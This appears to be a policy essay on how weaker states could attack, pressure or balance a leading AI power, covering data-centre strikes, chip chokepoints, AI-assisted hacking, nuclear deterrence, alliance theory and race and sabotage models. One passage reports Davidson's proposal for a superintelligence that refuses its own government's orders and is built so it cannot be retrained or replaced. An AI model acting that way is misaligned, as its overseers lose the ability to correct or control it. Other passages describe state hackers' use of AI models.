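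The attacks came while the Emirates were building one of the largest AI sites outside the United States. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced in May a single 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with a capacity roughly equal to the output of five large nuclear reactors. G42, an AI company controlled by the Emirati national security adviser, leads the work with American partners. The first part is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster.

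In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and included a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project later confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war.

By September, Emirati officials were quietly revising the plan, according to six people familiar with the matter cited in a Reuters report, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). The Emirates will probably build a network of data centres across the country instead of one campus of ten square miles. Officials were considering putting some of them underground, and the most sensitive ones inside mountains in the north and north-east. The redesign also includes missile and drone interceptors, jamming equipment, more backup power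 and cooling, and probably blast-resistant concrete.

All of these sources were anonymous, and Reuters could not find out how close the new plan was to approval or what it would cost. G42 said work was progressing as planned and it continually reviewed the details. The first phase went ahead at the original site, with some added protection. Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* on 8 December that two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete. The war was still going on that week, according to Arab News' *Leaders at Doha Forum voice frustration* (2026).

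The campus is a good test of the two adversary models because Washington negotiated it with China in mind. In return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, the Emirates agreed to cut their AI ties with China and invest in American data centres. Neither promise protects the campus from drones. The first may have increased the danger, as Muhammad Saad argues in Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026). He calls the terms a loyalty test and notes that G42, which passed it, was one of only two non-American firms on the Guards' target list. Iran would probably have attacked Amazon anyway, since it was striking countries that hosted American bases. But Saad is right that a measure against one adversary can draw attacks from another.

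Other states could copy Iran. Russia has missiles and drones that can reach data centres in Europe, and North Korea can reach South Korea and Japan. Data-centre equipment is hard to hide and easy to disable. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, told the Financial Times that knocking out some of the cooling units can take a data centre offline. Undersea cables are exposed as well. Kahn counts seventeen through the Red Sea, which carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa.

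Motive is harder to generalise. Iran was already under bombardment, so the threat of American retaliation did little to deter it. Russia and North Korea are not under bombardment, and either would risk starting a war by bombing an American company's site in an allied country. The Gulf strikes are therefore strong evidence of what a weaker state will do to data centres within its reach once a war has begun, but poor evidence that it would attack them in peacetime. They also provide almost no evidence about sites in the United States, where most American compute is.

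### Chokepoints in chip production

Allies can hurt the leader more quietly by cutting off supplies. They have the most leverage at chokepoints, which are production steps that only one or a few suppliers can perform. The best known in AI is making extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which the Dutch firm ASML does. These machines fire a laser at droplets of molten tin to produce light with a very short wavelength, which can print finer lines. Mirrors direct the light onto a patterned plate and then onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating, printing the circuit. Chipmakers without these machines can partly compensate by using older ones, but they need more steps and waste more chips.

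The Dutch government has the legal power to use this chokepoint because ASML needs a licence to export the machines. The government has kept them out of China since 2019, at American urging. Using the same power against American interests would be much harder.

If the Netherlands refused to supply ASML's chipmaking machines, Washington could stop their production in return, because they depend on American parts, including light sources from an ASML subsidiary in San Diego. Most of ASML's customers are also not American, so a refusal would first hurt TSMC in Taiwan, then ASML's own revenue, and only later Nvidia and the American AI companies. The effects would also be slow. Chipmakers would keep the machines they already have, although these would gradually work less well without Dutch spare parts and engineers. The refusal would mainly prevent new factories from opening.

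Suppliers in Japan and South Korea could disrupt chip production sooner than ASML could. Factories continuously use up light-sensitive coatings from Japan and cannot store them for years. Every advanced AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from South Korea. Planners who look only for monopolies will put ASML first and overlook how many weeks a factory could keep running without each supplier.

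Japan put this kind of pressure on South Korea, a fellow American ally, in July 2019, when it tightened export controls on three materials that South Korean companies needed for chips and displays, including some of those coatings. The Japanese government cited security, but the decision followed South Korean court rulings on wartime forced labour, and most observers saw it as retaliation. South Korean factories kept running because Japan continued to approve many shipments. The South Korean government funded domestic alternatives and companies looked for other suppliers, so Japanese firms permanently lost some business. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

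This case supports both sides of the argument over adversary models. It shows that a friendly democracy may use a chokepoint over a grievance unrelated to technology, which a planner who thinks only about China would miss. But it also shows that the threat quickly loses value once the customer starts looking for other suppliers. ASML would be harder to replace than a chemical supplier, since competitors would probably need a decade or more to match its machines. However, unlike Japan, the Netherlands would put its own defence at risk by using this leverage. There is very good evidence that allies have the means to harm American AI, but for now only this analogy suggests that they would.

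### Hacking with AI that anyone can get

North Korea, Russia and Iran can use frontier models without building them. Their hackers can open accounts with American AI companies under false names, or download a free model, most likely a Chinese one, and run it where no company can watch them or cut them off. They use AI for the laborious parts of hacking: researching targets, writing convincing messages in good English, debugging code, and sorting through stolen documents.

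Each country has its own motive. North Korea mainly wants money, so it steals cryptocurrency and places workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that some of these workers held technical jobs with Claude's help but could not write basic code or professional English without it. Russia wants intelligence and an advantage in its war against Ukraine. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that used a freely available Chinese model to generate commands while running, and linked it to Russian military intelligence. Iran uses hacking to retaliate against stronger enemies.

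It is much harder to say how much AI adds. North Korea was stealing large sums before these models existed, so its total takings do not show how much AI contributes. In February 2026, Google's threat analysts reported that North Korean and Iranian groups were using its Gemini model to research targets and prepare their approaches. They had not seen any state group make a breakthrough that fundamentally changed the threat.

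That finding is not very reassuring, for two reasons. First, Google can observe misuse of Gemini but not of a model running on a computer in Pyongyang, and a careful group would use the local model for its most sensitive work. Second, the finding will soon be out of date. If Chinese developers release free models that trail the American frontier by only several months, hackers can download next year roughly what only a few companies offer today.

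Defenders also get better tools, often before attackers do, because AI companies can give trusted customers access first. Large banks and AI laboratories may therefore gain more than their attackers. Small hospitals and water utilities with old software and no security staff probably will not, and Iran has had most of its success against targets of this kind. Cyberattacks are therefore most likely to harm the leader's society rather than its AI programme. Theft of model weights would be an exception, because it could give the leader's technology to a rival.

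There is good evidence of how often states use this route, but poor evidence of how severe the harm is. Several companies and governments have documented all three states using AI, but none has shown that AI turned a weak hacking service into one that could cause a national disaster.

### Could AI make nuclear weapons useless?

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. As long as Russia has this ability, the United States cannot impose its will on Russia in matters the Kremlin considers vital, however rich or advanced the United States becomes. A state that expected to lose this ability would have a strong motive to act first. Among the non-dominant countries, Russia and North Korea have the most to fear, since both rely on nuclear weapons to offset American superiority in almost everything else.

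In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described how AI might take away a country's ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack. An attacker could find and destroy all of the other side's weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could also disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences good enough to stop any weapons that survived.

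AI could plausibly help against mobile missile launchers, submarines and command networks. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and software could search them for mobile launchers, whose appearance and speed are partly public. To find submarines, software could combine faint traces from thousands of sensors, and underwater drones could join the search. The command networks may be the weakest point. Better aim would not let a missile reach a bunker 700 metres underground, but AI might find a flaw in the digital systems that connect the bunker to the weapons.

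Fearon, as summarised by Rendall and colleagues, argues instead that countermeasures would hold even against superintelligence. Winter-Levy and Lalwani make a similar case in more detail, starting with submarines. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar hardly works through seawater, which also distorts sound, and shipping makes the oceans noisier every year. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one would defeat the purpose of the attack.

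On land, the defender can hide launchers under nets or in tunnels, build decoys, and move the real launchers at night or under cloud. In a crisis, it could shoot down satellites. Most of these measures are cheap and need no advanced AI, so countries without it can still use them.

The attacker also could test parts of its plan but could not rehearse a complete first strike or a cyberattack on the enemy's real command network. A president would have to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons trusting that a computer system had found every target. Even a strike that was 95 percent effective could leave Russia enough warheads to destroy many American cities. Winter-Levy adds that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders thought the public would not tolerate it.

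These arguments are strongest for Russia, which has thousands of warheads and a proven submarine fleet. They are weaker for North Korea, a small country that American satellites watch closely and that has only a few dozen warheads, mostly for land-based missiles. North Korea can still dig tunnels and build decoys, and one surviving missile could kill a very large number of people in Seoul or Tokyo, but it has much less room for error than Russia and more reason to panic.

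Speed is the main point of dispute. Winter-Levy concedes that other states could be temporarily vulnerable if AI improved faster than they adapted their forces. He distinguishes changes that everyone can see, such as filling an ocean with sensors, from better software for analyzing intelligence a country has already collected. Other governments would notice the sensors and have time to respond, but they might not know about the software. He still expects armed forces to need years to test and adopt anything this important, even if the technology arrived overnight.

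The countermeasures argument looks stronger than the case that a disarming strike could work. It relies on known physics and cheap equipment, while the opposing case relies partly on inventions that nobody can yet describe. The danger remains, because a frightened government acts on what it believes, even if it is wrong. Rendall and colleagues add that weaker states losing ground may be tempted to automate launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Hidden progress by the leader makes this worse, because a rival cannot check whether its own weapons are still safe and may assume they are not. A frightened state could also try to sabotage the leader's AI projects before they are finished.

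The evidence for this route is the weakest of any route, because no historical case settles the matter. But the possible harm is by far the largest, and better American technology would not reduce it and might well increase it.

### Slowing the leader or reversing its lead

Most of these harms delay the leader and cost it money without bringing anyone else closer to overtaking it. Iran disabled one of Amazon's 39 cloud regions and crippled another, but Haranas reports that Amazon still planned $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, most of it on new infrastructure. Phishing and cryptocurrency theft do not slow the training of frontier models. A few months without Japanese coatings would delay new chips for all of TSMC's customers.

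A lead reverses only if the rival gains or if the leader loses far more than the rival does. Stolen weights could reverse the American lead if they reached China. So could a Dutch embargo that lasted for years, because China already has to manage without ASML's best machines and has been investing in substitutes, while the American advantage depends on a steady supply of newer chips. A nuclear war would also end the lead.

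A leader that is further ahead can withstand a longer delay without losing its lead, as Aschenbrenner argued about pauses for safety. If the lead is only a few months, a six-month delay from a missile strike or a licensing dispute could put China first. Planners who believe a few months will decide the contest therefore have the most reason to worry about Iran, Japan and the Netherlands, even if China is the only country they are trying to beat.

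## Do weaker states combine against a leader or side with it?

A single middle power can delay the leading AI power or raise its costs, but a group could do much more. If Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea stopped shipments together, chipmakers would lose several essential inputs at once. The broad model is therefore much more worrying if weaker states tend to combine. They have often combined against strong armies on their own continent, but much less often against a distant naval and trading power. In 2026, many governments are hedging by keeping ties with both Washington and Beijing so as not to depend on either.

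### Power, threat and the size of the lead

Balance-of-power theory starts from the fact that no world government protects states from one another. A state that becomes much stronger than the rest could dominate them, so they try to check it. Theorists call this balancing. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, distinguishes internal balancing, in which a state builds up its own capabilities, from external balancing, in which states form alliances.

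Bandwagoning, the opposite of balancing, means joining the stronger side. Kenneth Waltz, a leading balance-of-power theorist, thought that states mostly balance, and wrote that in international politics "success leads to failure". Randall Schweller quotes him in his 1994 article *Bandwagoning for Profit*, but argues that states often join the stronger side in the hope of gain rather than out of fear. A government that follows Washington's rules to get Nvidia chips fits Schweller's description well.

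The simplest version of the theory fits the Cold War poorly. Western Europe and Japan sided with the United States, even though it was richer and stronger than the Soviet Union. In 1985, Stephen Walt explained this by arguing that states balance against threats, and that how threatening a state is depends on its power, how close it is, how well its forces can attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. The Soviet Union was weaker overall, but it was nearby, had a huge army suited to invasion, and frightened its neighbours.

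The United States has by far the most power in AI, but China is much closer to Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and Russia is closer to the Netherlands. By Walt's reasoning, the allies with the most leverage over American chips should side with Washington as long as they fear a neighbour more. Their alignment could shift even if the technology stayed the same, for example if Washington withdrew its military protection or if allies came to see American intentions as hostile.

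William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that a large enough lead discourages balancing. One or two states can match a leader that is only slightly stronger than the next state by rearming or forming an alliance, but matching a much stronger leader takes a large coalition. Its members have to agree on who contributes what, each is tempted to leave the work to the others, and the leader can punish or buy off whoever joins first. Geography also protects the United States. A country in Europe or Asia that armed itself heavily enough to check American power would alarm its neighbours first, and they might turn to Washington for help.

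American strategists still disagree about how weaker states respond to a leader. According to Defense Priorities, supporters of American primacy believe global dominance is stable, while opponents expect it to exhaust the United States and provoke other powers into balancing against it.

If Wohlforth is right, extending the lead over China also makes a hostile coalition less likely, which supports the single-rival model. However, he was describing a lead that the United States already had. While a lead is still growing, other governments may conclude that they have only a few years left to act together effectively. If Walt is right, how a leader gets ahead also matters, because denying chips or models to allies could both widen the lead and make American intentions look worse.

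### Five centuries of alliances

The best test of these ideas is Levy and Thompson's *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010). They compared how great powers had formed coalitions over the last five centuries on the European continent, where the leading state was the one with the strongest army, and in the global maritime system, where it was the one with the strongest navy. They examined whether coalitions against the leader became more frequent and larger as power became more concentrated. For sea powers, they also compared alliances against the leader with alliances on its side.

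In Europe, great powers often combined against a state that threatened to dominate the continent, but much less often against the leading sea power. When power at sea was more concentrated, opposing coalitions were fewer and smaller. Great powers also allied with the leading sea power more often, and in larger groups, than they allied against it. Levy and Thompson conclude that the lack of a coalition against the United States after the Cold War was not puzzling.

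The blog post *Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010) reproduces their explanation at length. An army can cross a border, occupy land and replace a government, but a navy can do very little of this to another great power. The leading sea powers (the Netherlands in the seventeenth century, Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth, and now the United States) were usually also the leading economies, and they wanted markets more than territory. Other countries resented their terms of trade but feared invasion far more. Some also allied with the sea power to get help against a neighbour or to benefit from the trading system it had built.

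These findings cover great powers, and most of the countries in the broad model are not great powers. They also concern coalitions, but a government can refuse an export licence without forming one. The five centuries include only a handful of leading sea powers, so the pattern is based on few independent cases.

Sea powers sometimes provoked coalitions, particularly when they interfered with other countries' trade. In 1780, Russia, Denmark and Sweden formed the League of Armed Neutrality because the British navy kept stopping and searching neutral merchant ships during Britain's war with France, Spain and the American colonies.

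### Is an AI leader more like a sea power or a land power?

The United States is a sea power, and so far its position in AI looks similar. American companies want to sell abroad, their customers benefit, and no country loses territory. On this evidence, a coalition against American AI is unlikely.

The comparison is weaker if the leader stops selling, because other states tolerated the leading trading powers partly for the gains they got from trade. Washington briefly cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, which gave allies good reason to doubt that they can count on similar gains from AI.

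The history of sea powers is even less reassuring if AI turns out to be a decisive weapon. Levy and Thompson's explanation depends on navies being unable to threaten another great power's survival. AI that could shut down a country's electricity or find its nuclear forces would let the leader make that threat at any distance. To other governments, such a leader would resemble a land power that bordered all of them.

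The leader's intentions matter too. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, warns that a dominant power might want a weaker country's land, a military base or a resource, according to a summary headed *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*. Europeans have reason to worry about this, since Donald Trump has repeatedly said he wants Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally. Past sea powers also took colonies, but rarely took territory from other great powers.

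### Hedging in 2026

*As the US and China divide the world into AI blocs* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Fortune, describes how governments are trying to deal with both sides. The American group is Pax Silica, whose members work together on AI supply chains. China's counterpart is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which has 29 founding members, including Pakistan and Russia. Broadly, the American side offers the most advanced chips and models, and the Chinese side offers cheaper, open ones.

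Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica and the Chinese agreement. Its AI minister went to Washington in June 2026 to join the first, and to Shanghai three weeks later for the signing of the second. The country has minerals and cheap electricity to offer. It signed an investment deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, for a "data center valley", and local officials say that Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. "Everyone is hedging," said Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat now at Harvard.

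That is probably an exaggeration. According to the same story, Kazakhstan is a rare example of a country that has tried to bridge the two groups. Its position is unusual because it borders both China and Russia and would run a serious risk by offending either. Many other governments buy from both sides, but that is a weaker form of hedging than joining both organisations.

Washington is also trying to stop countries from working with both sides. The State Department said that countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica while they take a substantial part in rival initiatives. Kyle Chan told the Associated Press that Beijing has to court third countries because, unlike Washington, it has no powerful network of allies. This gives what he calls "swing countries" some power over both governments.

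In AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025), Leicht predicted that countries' ability to hedge would depend on what the two great powers thought they were competing for. If both powers treated AI as a weapon and restricted access to it, middle powers would have to choose a patron and prove that they could keep its secrets. If they treated it as a commodity like oil, a country with enough income could deal with both. He thought countries would face the hardest choice if America restricted its models while China gave its own away. They would then have to either pay for access to the frontier or settle for something cheaper, which they might regret if the restricted models suddenly became essential to their security.

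Late 2026 looks most like the third case, but the match is imperfect because Washington has lifted its June restrictions and still wants to sell chips. If Washington does force countries to choose, some countries now hedging will side with the United States and others with China. A planner should want to know in advance which side each would choose, because a rule meant to test loyalty could push a useful mineral supplier toward Beijing.

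### Can middle powers act together?

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues for collective action. It holds that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but that together they can keep some control over the technology they use. The aim is to preserve a choice between the United States and China, which is closer to group hedging than to an alliance against the leader.

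Gideon Rachman is more doubtful in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026). He argues that smaller countries are already dangerously dependent on the great powers and that American and Chinese dominance in AI will make this worse. He wrote just after the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen in November, a meeting nicknamed "Yalta 2.0" after the 1945 conference where three great powers discussed the future of Europe. Rachman thought the Shenzhen meeting produced nothing significant but was still chilling.

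Dependence on the leader gives weaker states a reason to combine against it, but also lets the leader punish them more easily for trying. In practice, their choice depends on whether they can withstand the losses that come before any benefit.

Leicht estimates that in the most ambitious version, a group of allied democracies could build its own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years, which he thinks the G7 countries other than the United States could afford. Split equally, this would cost each of the six governments about $21 billion a year. But the total of $125 billion a year is only about a fifth of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend in 2026. The comparison is a little unfair, since the companies also spend on much besides frontier training, but it suggests that $500 billion would keep the group near the frontier rather than put it in the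 lead.

Governments also have an incentive to let others pay. A government that stayed out of the project could hope to buy access to the model later, while one that joined would risk losing access to American models in the meantime. The new models would probably run on Nvidia chips, so Washington could stop the project by refusing export licences, unless the group's own chip suppliers threatened to retaliate. In an interview summarised by Reed (2026), Leicht admits that several of the strategies he discusses probably won't happen.

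Cheaper options involve much less conflict with the leader. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers should compete at adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies, where they could even lead. Chatham House suggests specialising in one part of the supply chain until other countries cannot do without it. Adapting frontier AI makes a country a better customer for the leader, while specialising makes it harder to bully and more able to hurt the leader if relations turn bad.

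### When do middle powers depend on the leader?

Alasdair Phillips-Robins, Teddy Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie study, argue that the right strategy for a middle power depends on two variables. One is the speed of progress at the frontier. The other is the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and free or cheap alternatives. Combining them produces four scenarios:

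| | Slow progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| **Large gap** | Tiered Access | Chokepoint World |
| **Small gap** | Adopt for Advantage | Transform or Die |

In Chokepoint World, a few companies build systems that others can't copy. This can happen only if performance keeps depending on huge amounts of compute, laboratories prevent distillation and protect their methods, and American export controls hold. Washington would then have the ability and the incentive to restrict access, and countries would divide into AI haves and have-nots. A middle power's best protection would be a position in the supply chain that made the United States reluctant to cut it off.

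The size of the gap affects other countries' dependence on the leader more than speed does. When the gap is small, a country that loses access to the best American model can switch to a free one and lose relatively little, so the leader can't threaten it with much. In that case, speed determines how quickly a country has to reorganise its economy around AI, which is why the two names in the bottom row differ. When the gap is large, the leader can withhold something valuable, and speed determines how long other countries have to respond.

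A hostile or at least defiant coalition therefore seems most likely in Tiered Access. Governments there would have both reason and time to combine, whereas in Chokepoint World a four-year project could be obsolete before it was finished. Fast progress with a large gap also favours separate deals, because Washington needs only a few suppliers and could offer each one access individually. This is an inference from the two variables, and a sudden cut-off could still unite the suppliers.

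It is hard to tell which scenario the world is in. Progress is fast, and Chan estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by several months or more. Whether that gap is small depends on the speed of progress, because if progress is twice as fast, a six-month lag means twice the difference in ability. Winter-Levy and his co-authors also point out that the variables are linked, since heavy spending on compute could accelerate progress and favour the leader.

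They recommend looking for measures that help in several scenarios, and think leverage over the supply chain is valuable in almost all of them. American planners should take that advice seriously, because if middle powers follow it, more of them will be able to withhold supplies.

### Davidson's bargain with the United States

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, proposes that middle powers help the United States beat China but insist on guarantees in return. He mainly means democracies that matter to the AI supply chain, such as the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. He expects American companies to develop superintelligence and thinks the United States could end up producing as much as 99 percent of world output. Until then, the United States needs its allies, because nobody can be sure it would beat China without them.

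Davidson wants middle powers to demand frontier AI on the same commercial terms American companies get, with comparable access for their armed forces. He thinks this could keep them prosperous even if they never build it themselves. AI needs factories, skilled people, suppliers and trusted brands to create value, and most of these are outside the United States. If AI companies compete on price and keep only a small share of the gains, as inventors of general-purpose technologies often have, much of the benefit will go to other countries.

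Middle powers could give the United States more to lose from refusing them access by hosting American data centres, becoming large customers, investing in the AI companies and supporting American foreign policy. They would also need an alternative to the United States, and Davidson sees only China. He wants them to be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States if Washington denies them adequate access. He accepts that this is far outside what governments currently discuss.

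But the United States might keep its promise only until it no longer needed anyone's help. Davidson suggests "kill switches", which would let allies destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access. His fallback is a superintelligence designed to refuse to help either great power crush other countries. He acknowledges that the refusal would bind Washington only if it could not retrain the system, replace it or bomb the building it ran in, so Americans would have to hand over a great deal of power to AI permanently. Other countries would also find the refusal very hard to verify.

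Davidson admits that living in the United Kingdom biases him. He argues that strong middle powers would protect the world against a failure of American democracy and could press for slower development. But he also lists drawbacks, including a greater risk of war, fiercer competition and more difficulty controlling biological weapons.

His bargain is strongest at the beginning, when the United States needs chips and would give up little by accepting his terms. The central threat is its weakest part. To carry it out, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would have to arm the neighbour they fear most, which Walt's theory suggests they would avoid, and Washington knows this. The threat is more believable from a country far from China, or from a government that has already lost American access and so has less to lose. Still, American planners should notice that a plan for helping them win includes conditions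 under which allies would supply China or destroy American data centres.

### What would count as balancing?

Planners who treat every independent policy as balancing will count too many countries as adversaries. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* finds that more and more countries want control over how companies build and use AI within their borders. Most of this is ordinary government. A better test of balancing is whether a government makes a real sacrifice to limit what the leader can force it or others to do.

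| Behaviour | What it is | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Joining both Pax Silica and China's organisation | Hedging | The country keeps two partners and weakens neither |
| Building national data centres with Nvidia chips | Development | The country gains capacity but still depends on American suppliers |
| Helping Washington in return for access | Bandwagoning | The country adds to the leader's power for a share of the gains |
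| Withholding supplies until Washington restores access | Hard bargaining | The pressure ends when Washington meets the demand |
| Paying for a shared frontier model that Washington cannot switch off | Balancing | The members give up money to remove a source of American pressure |
| Agreeing with other suppliers to slow the American AI programme | Balancing | The members lose sales in order to reduce the leader's advantage |
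| Redirecting chips or chipmaking machines from the United States to China | Balancing | The supplier strengthens the rival at the leader's expense |

Some scholars would add "soft balancing", in which weaker states use diplomacy, trade rules or international organisations to frustrate the leader. Critics object that this is hard to distinguish from normal disagreement. The objection is strong in AI, where a European regulation that annoys American companies may have been written for European voters. Iran's strikes on Amazon do not fit the table either, because they were retaliation by a country already at war.

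By this test, the Brookings proposal would become balancing only if its members funded something that reduced American power over them. Planners would get earlier warning from budgets and export rules than from speeches. The clearest signs would be several supplier countries adopting matching licence rules for sales to the United States, or governments committing money to a shared model and to chips that Washington does not control.

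## How do racing and deterrence change with more than two players?

Weaker states can affect the leader without forming an alliance. A state that enters the race may push the others to cut corners on safety, and a state that fears the outcome may attack the leader's AI projects. Extra racers usually make a race more dangerous, but can make it safer under some conditions. Extra potential attackers can also raise or lower the chance of an attack, depending on whether each has its own reasons to attack or would rather leave it to another state.

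### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

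A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If the maximum capability, μ, is large, the teams differ so much in capability that skipping precautions rarely changes the winner, but if μ is small, a careless team can easily overtake a more capable one.

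Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. It stops cutting precautions when the gain equals the loss:

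$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

The teams take full precautions if μ is at least *en*. Safety falls as *n* rises because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while the reward for overtaking the others stays the same.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solve two cases in which the teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can be careful while weak ones take more risks. If every team knows everyone's capability, the strongest always wins and takes only as many precautions as its lead over the second-strongest team allows. The table applies their formulas to races with two teams and with five, with enmity set at 0.5.

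| What each team knows | Risk of disaster if recklessness helps a lot (μ = 1) | Risk of disaster if recklessness helps little (μ = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% with two teams, 60% with five | 0% with two teams, 0% with five |
| Its own capability | 56% with two teams, 72% with five | 3% with two teams, 1% with five |
| Everyone's capability | 42% with two teams, 67% with five | 10% with two teams, 22% with five |

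More teams usually mean more risk, but the middle row has an exception. When teams know only their own capability and recklessness helps little, going from two teams to five lowers the risk. Only weak teams gamble in this case, so a disaster requires a weak winner, and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend merging teams in most situations, and think splitting them would help only in very specific ones.

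A country adds to *n* only if it has a real chance of winning, which most non-dominant countries do not. When capabilities are public, a distant third has no effect because the leader responds only to the team in second place. The allied project that Leicht estimates would cost $500 billion would count as a new team if it got close to the frontier, though probably one with little enmity toward Washington. Companies matter more at present. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), at least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, so even a contest between two countries has many teams.

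*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds a little experimental evidence. People raced in pairs, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. In a race among ten, nine players are behind the leader, so larger races would be more dangerous if this behaviour carried over from pairs.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran a similar game with AI models as the players, in groups of two to five. A safe move took a player forward by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5, but unsafe moves increased the chance that the winner would lose everything. Adding players had no consistent effect, because each model reacted differently. Some models could state the rules correctly but still lost track of the race, so the experiment is poor evidence about governments. The game also put only the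 winner at risk, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

### What does MAIM require?

A country that cannot win the race may still be able to stop its rivals from winning. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a theory of deterrence on this possibility, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it. They therefore expect states to sabotage any project that seems close to success, and they expect this threat to deter everyone from racing for dominance. Sabotage could begin with hackers quietly spoiling a training run and escalate to missile strikes on data centres.

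MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine, but nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, while MAIM threatens to wreck the AI before its makers finish it. For this reason, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) says that MAIM depends neither on retaliation nor on knowing who did the damage. Rivals must still be able to see the project, damage it and tolerate the victim's response.

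A government can't easily tell how close a rival is to superintelligence, because satellites can find a large data centre but not a better algorithm. AI Frontiers gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Progress could also come in bursts too quick for spies to report, or in many laboratories at once. A government could therefore attack because it mistook a harmless cloud-computing programme for a sprint to superintelligence, or it could miss a real sprint. Spying also makes the rival more nervous, because a spy who can measure its progress can often steal its work too.

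Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts put months or years between AI taking over its own research and the arrival of superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also want governments to agree on inspections. But if Armstrong and his co-authors are right, a leader that can see a rival close behind takes fewer precautions, so the openness that makes sabotage more accurate could also make the race less safe.

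Data centres are vulnerable to attack because they are big, hot and hard to bury, and Iran has put several of Amazon's out of action for months. Hendrycks and Khoja add that laboratories have poor security and that the supply chain for AI chips is fragile. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND researcher Michael Mazarr doubts that these weaknesses are enough. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The disagreement is partly over what counts as success. A few successful strikes might delay a project by six months, but stopping a large country's AI programme would take far more.

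A saboteur has to expect some retaliation, even though it does not have to threaten any itself. Mazarr thinks that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so there will be no obvious moment when an attack is worth a war. He and two colleagues warned earlier that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that the proposal in its current form fails the usual conditions for stable deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can deter even if its trigger is vague. For example, no country has tested how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to bring a nuclear response.

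Some RAND researchers would rather make sabotage pointless. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make their societies more resilient. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want AI infrastructure that can survive an attack. Resilience helps against any attacker, including countries such as Russia that a promise between the United States and China would not bind.

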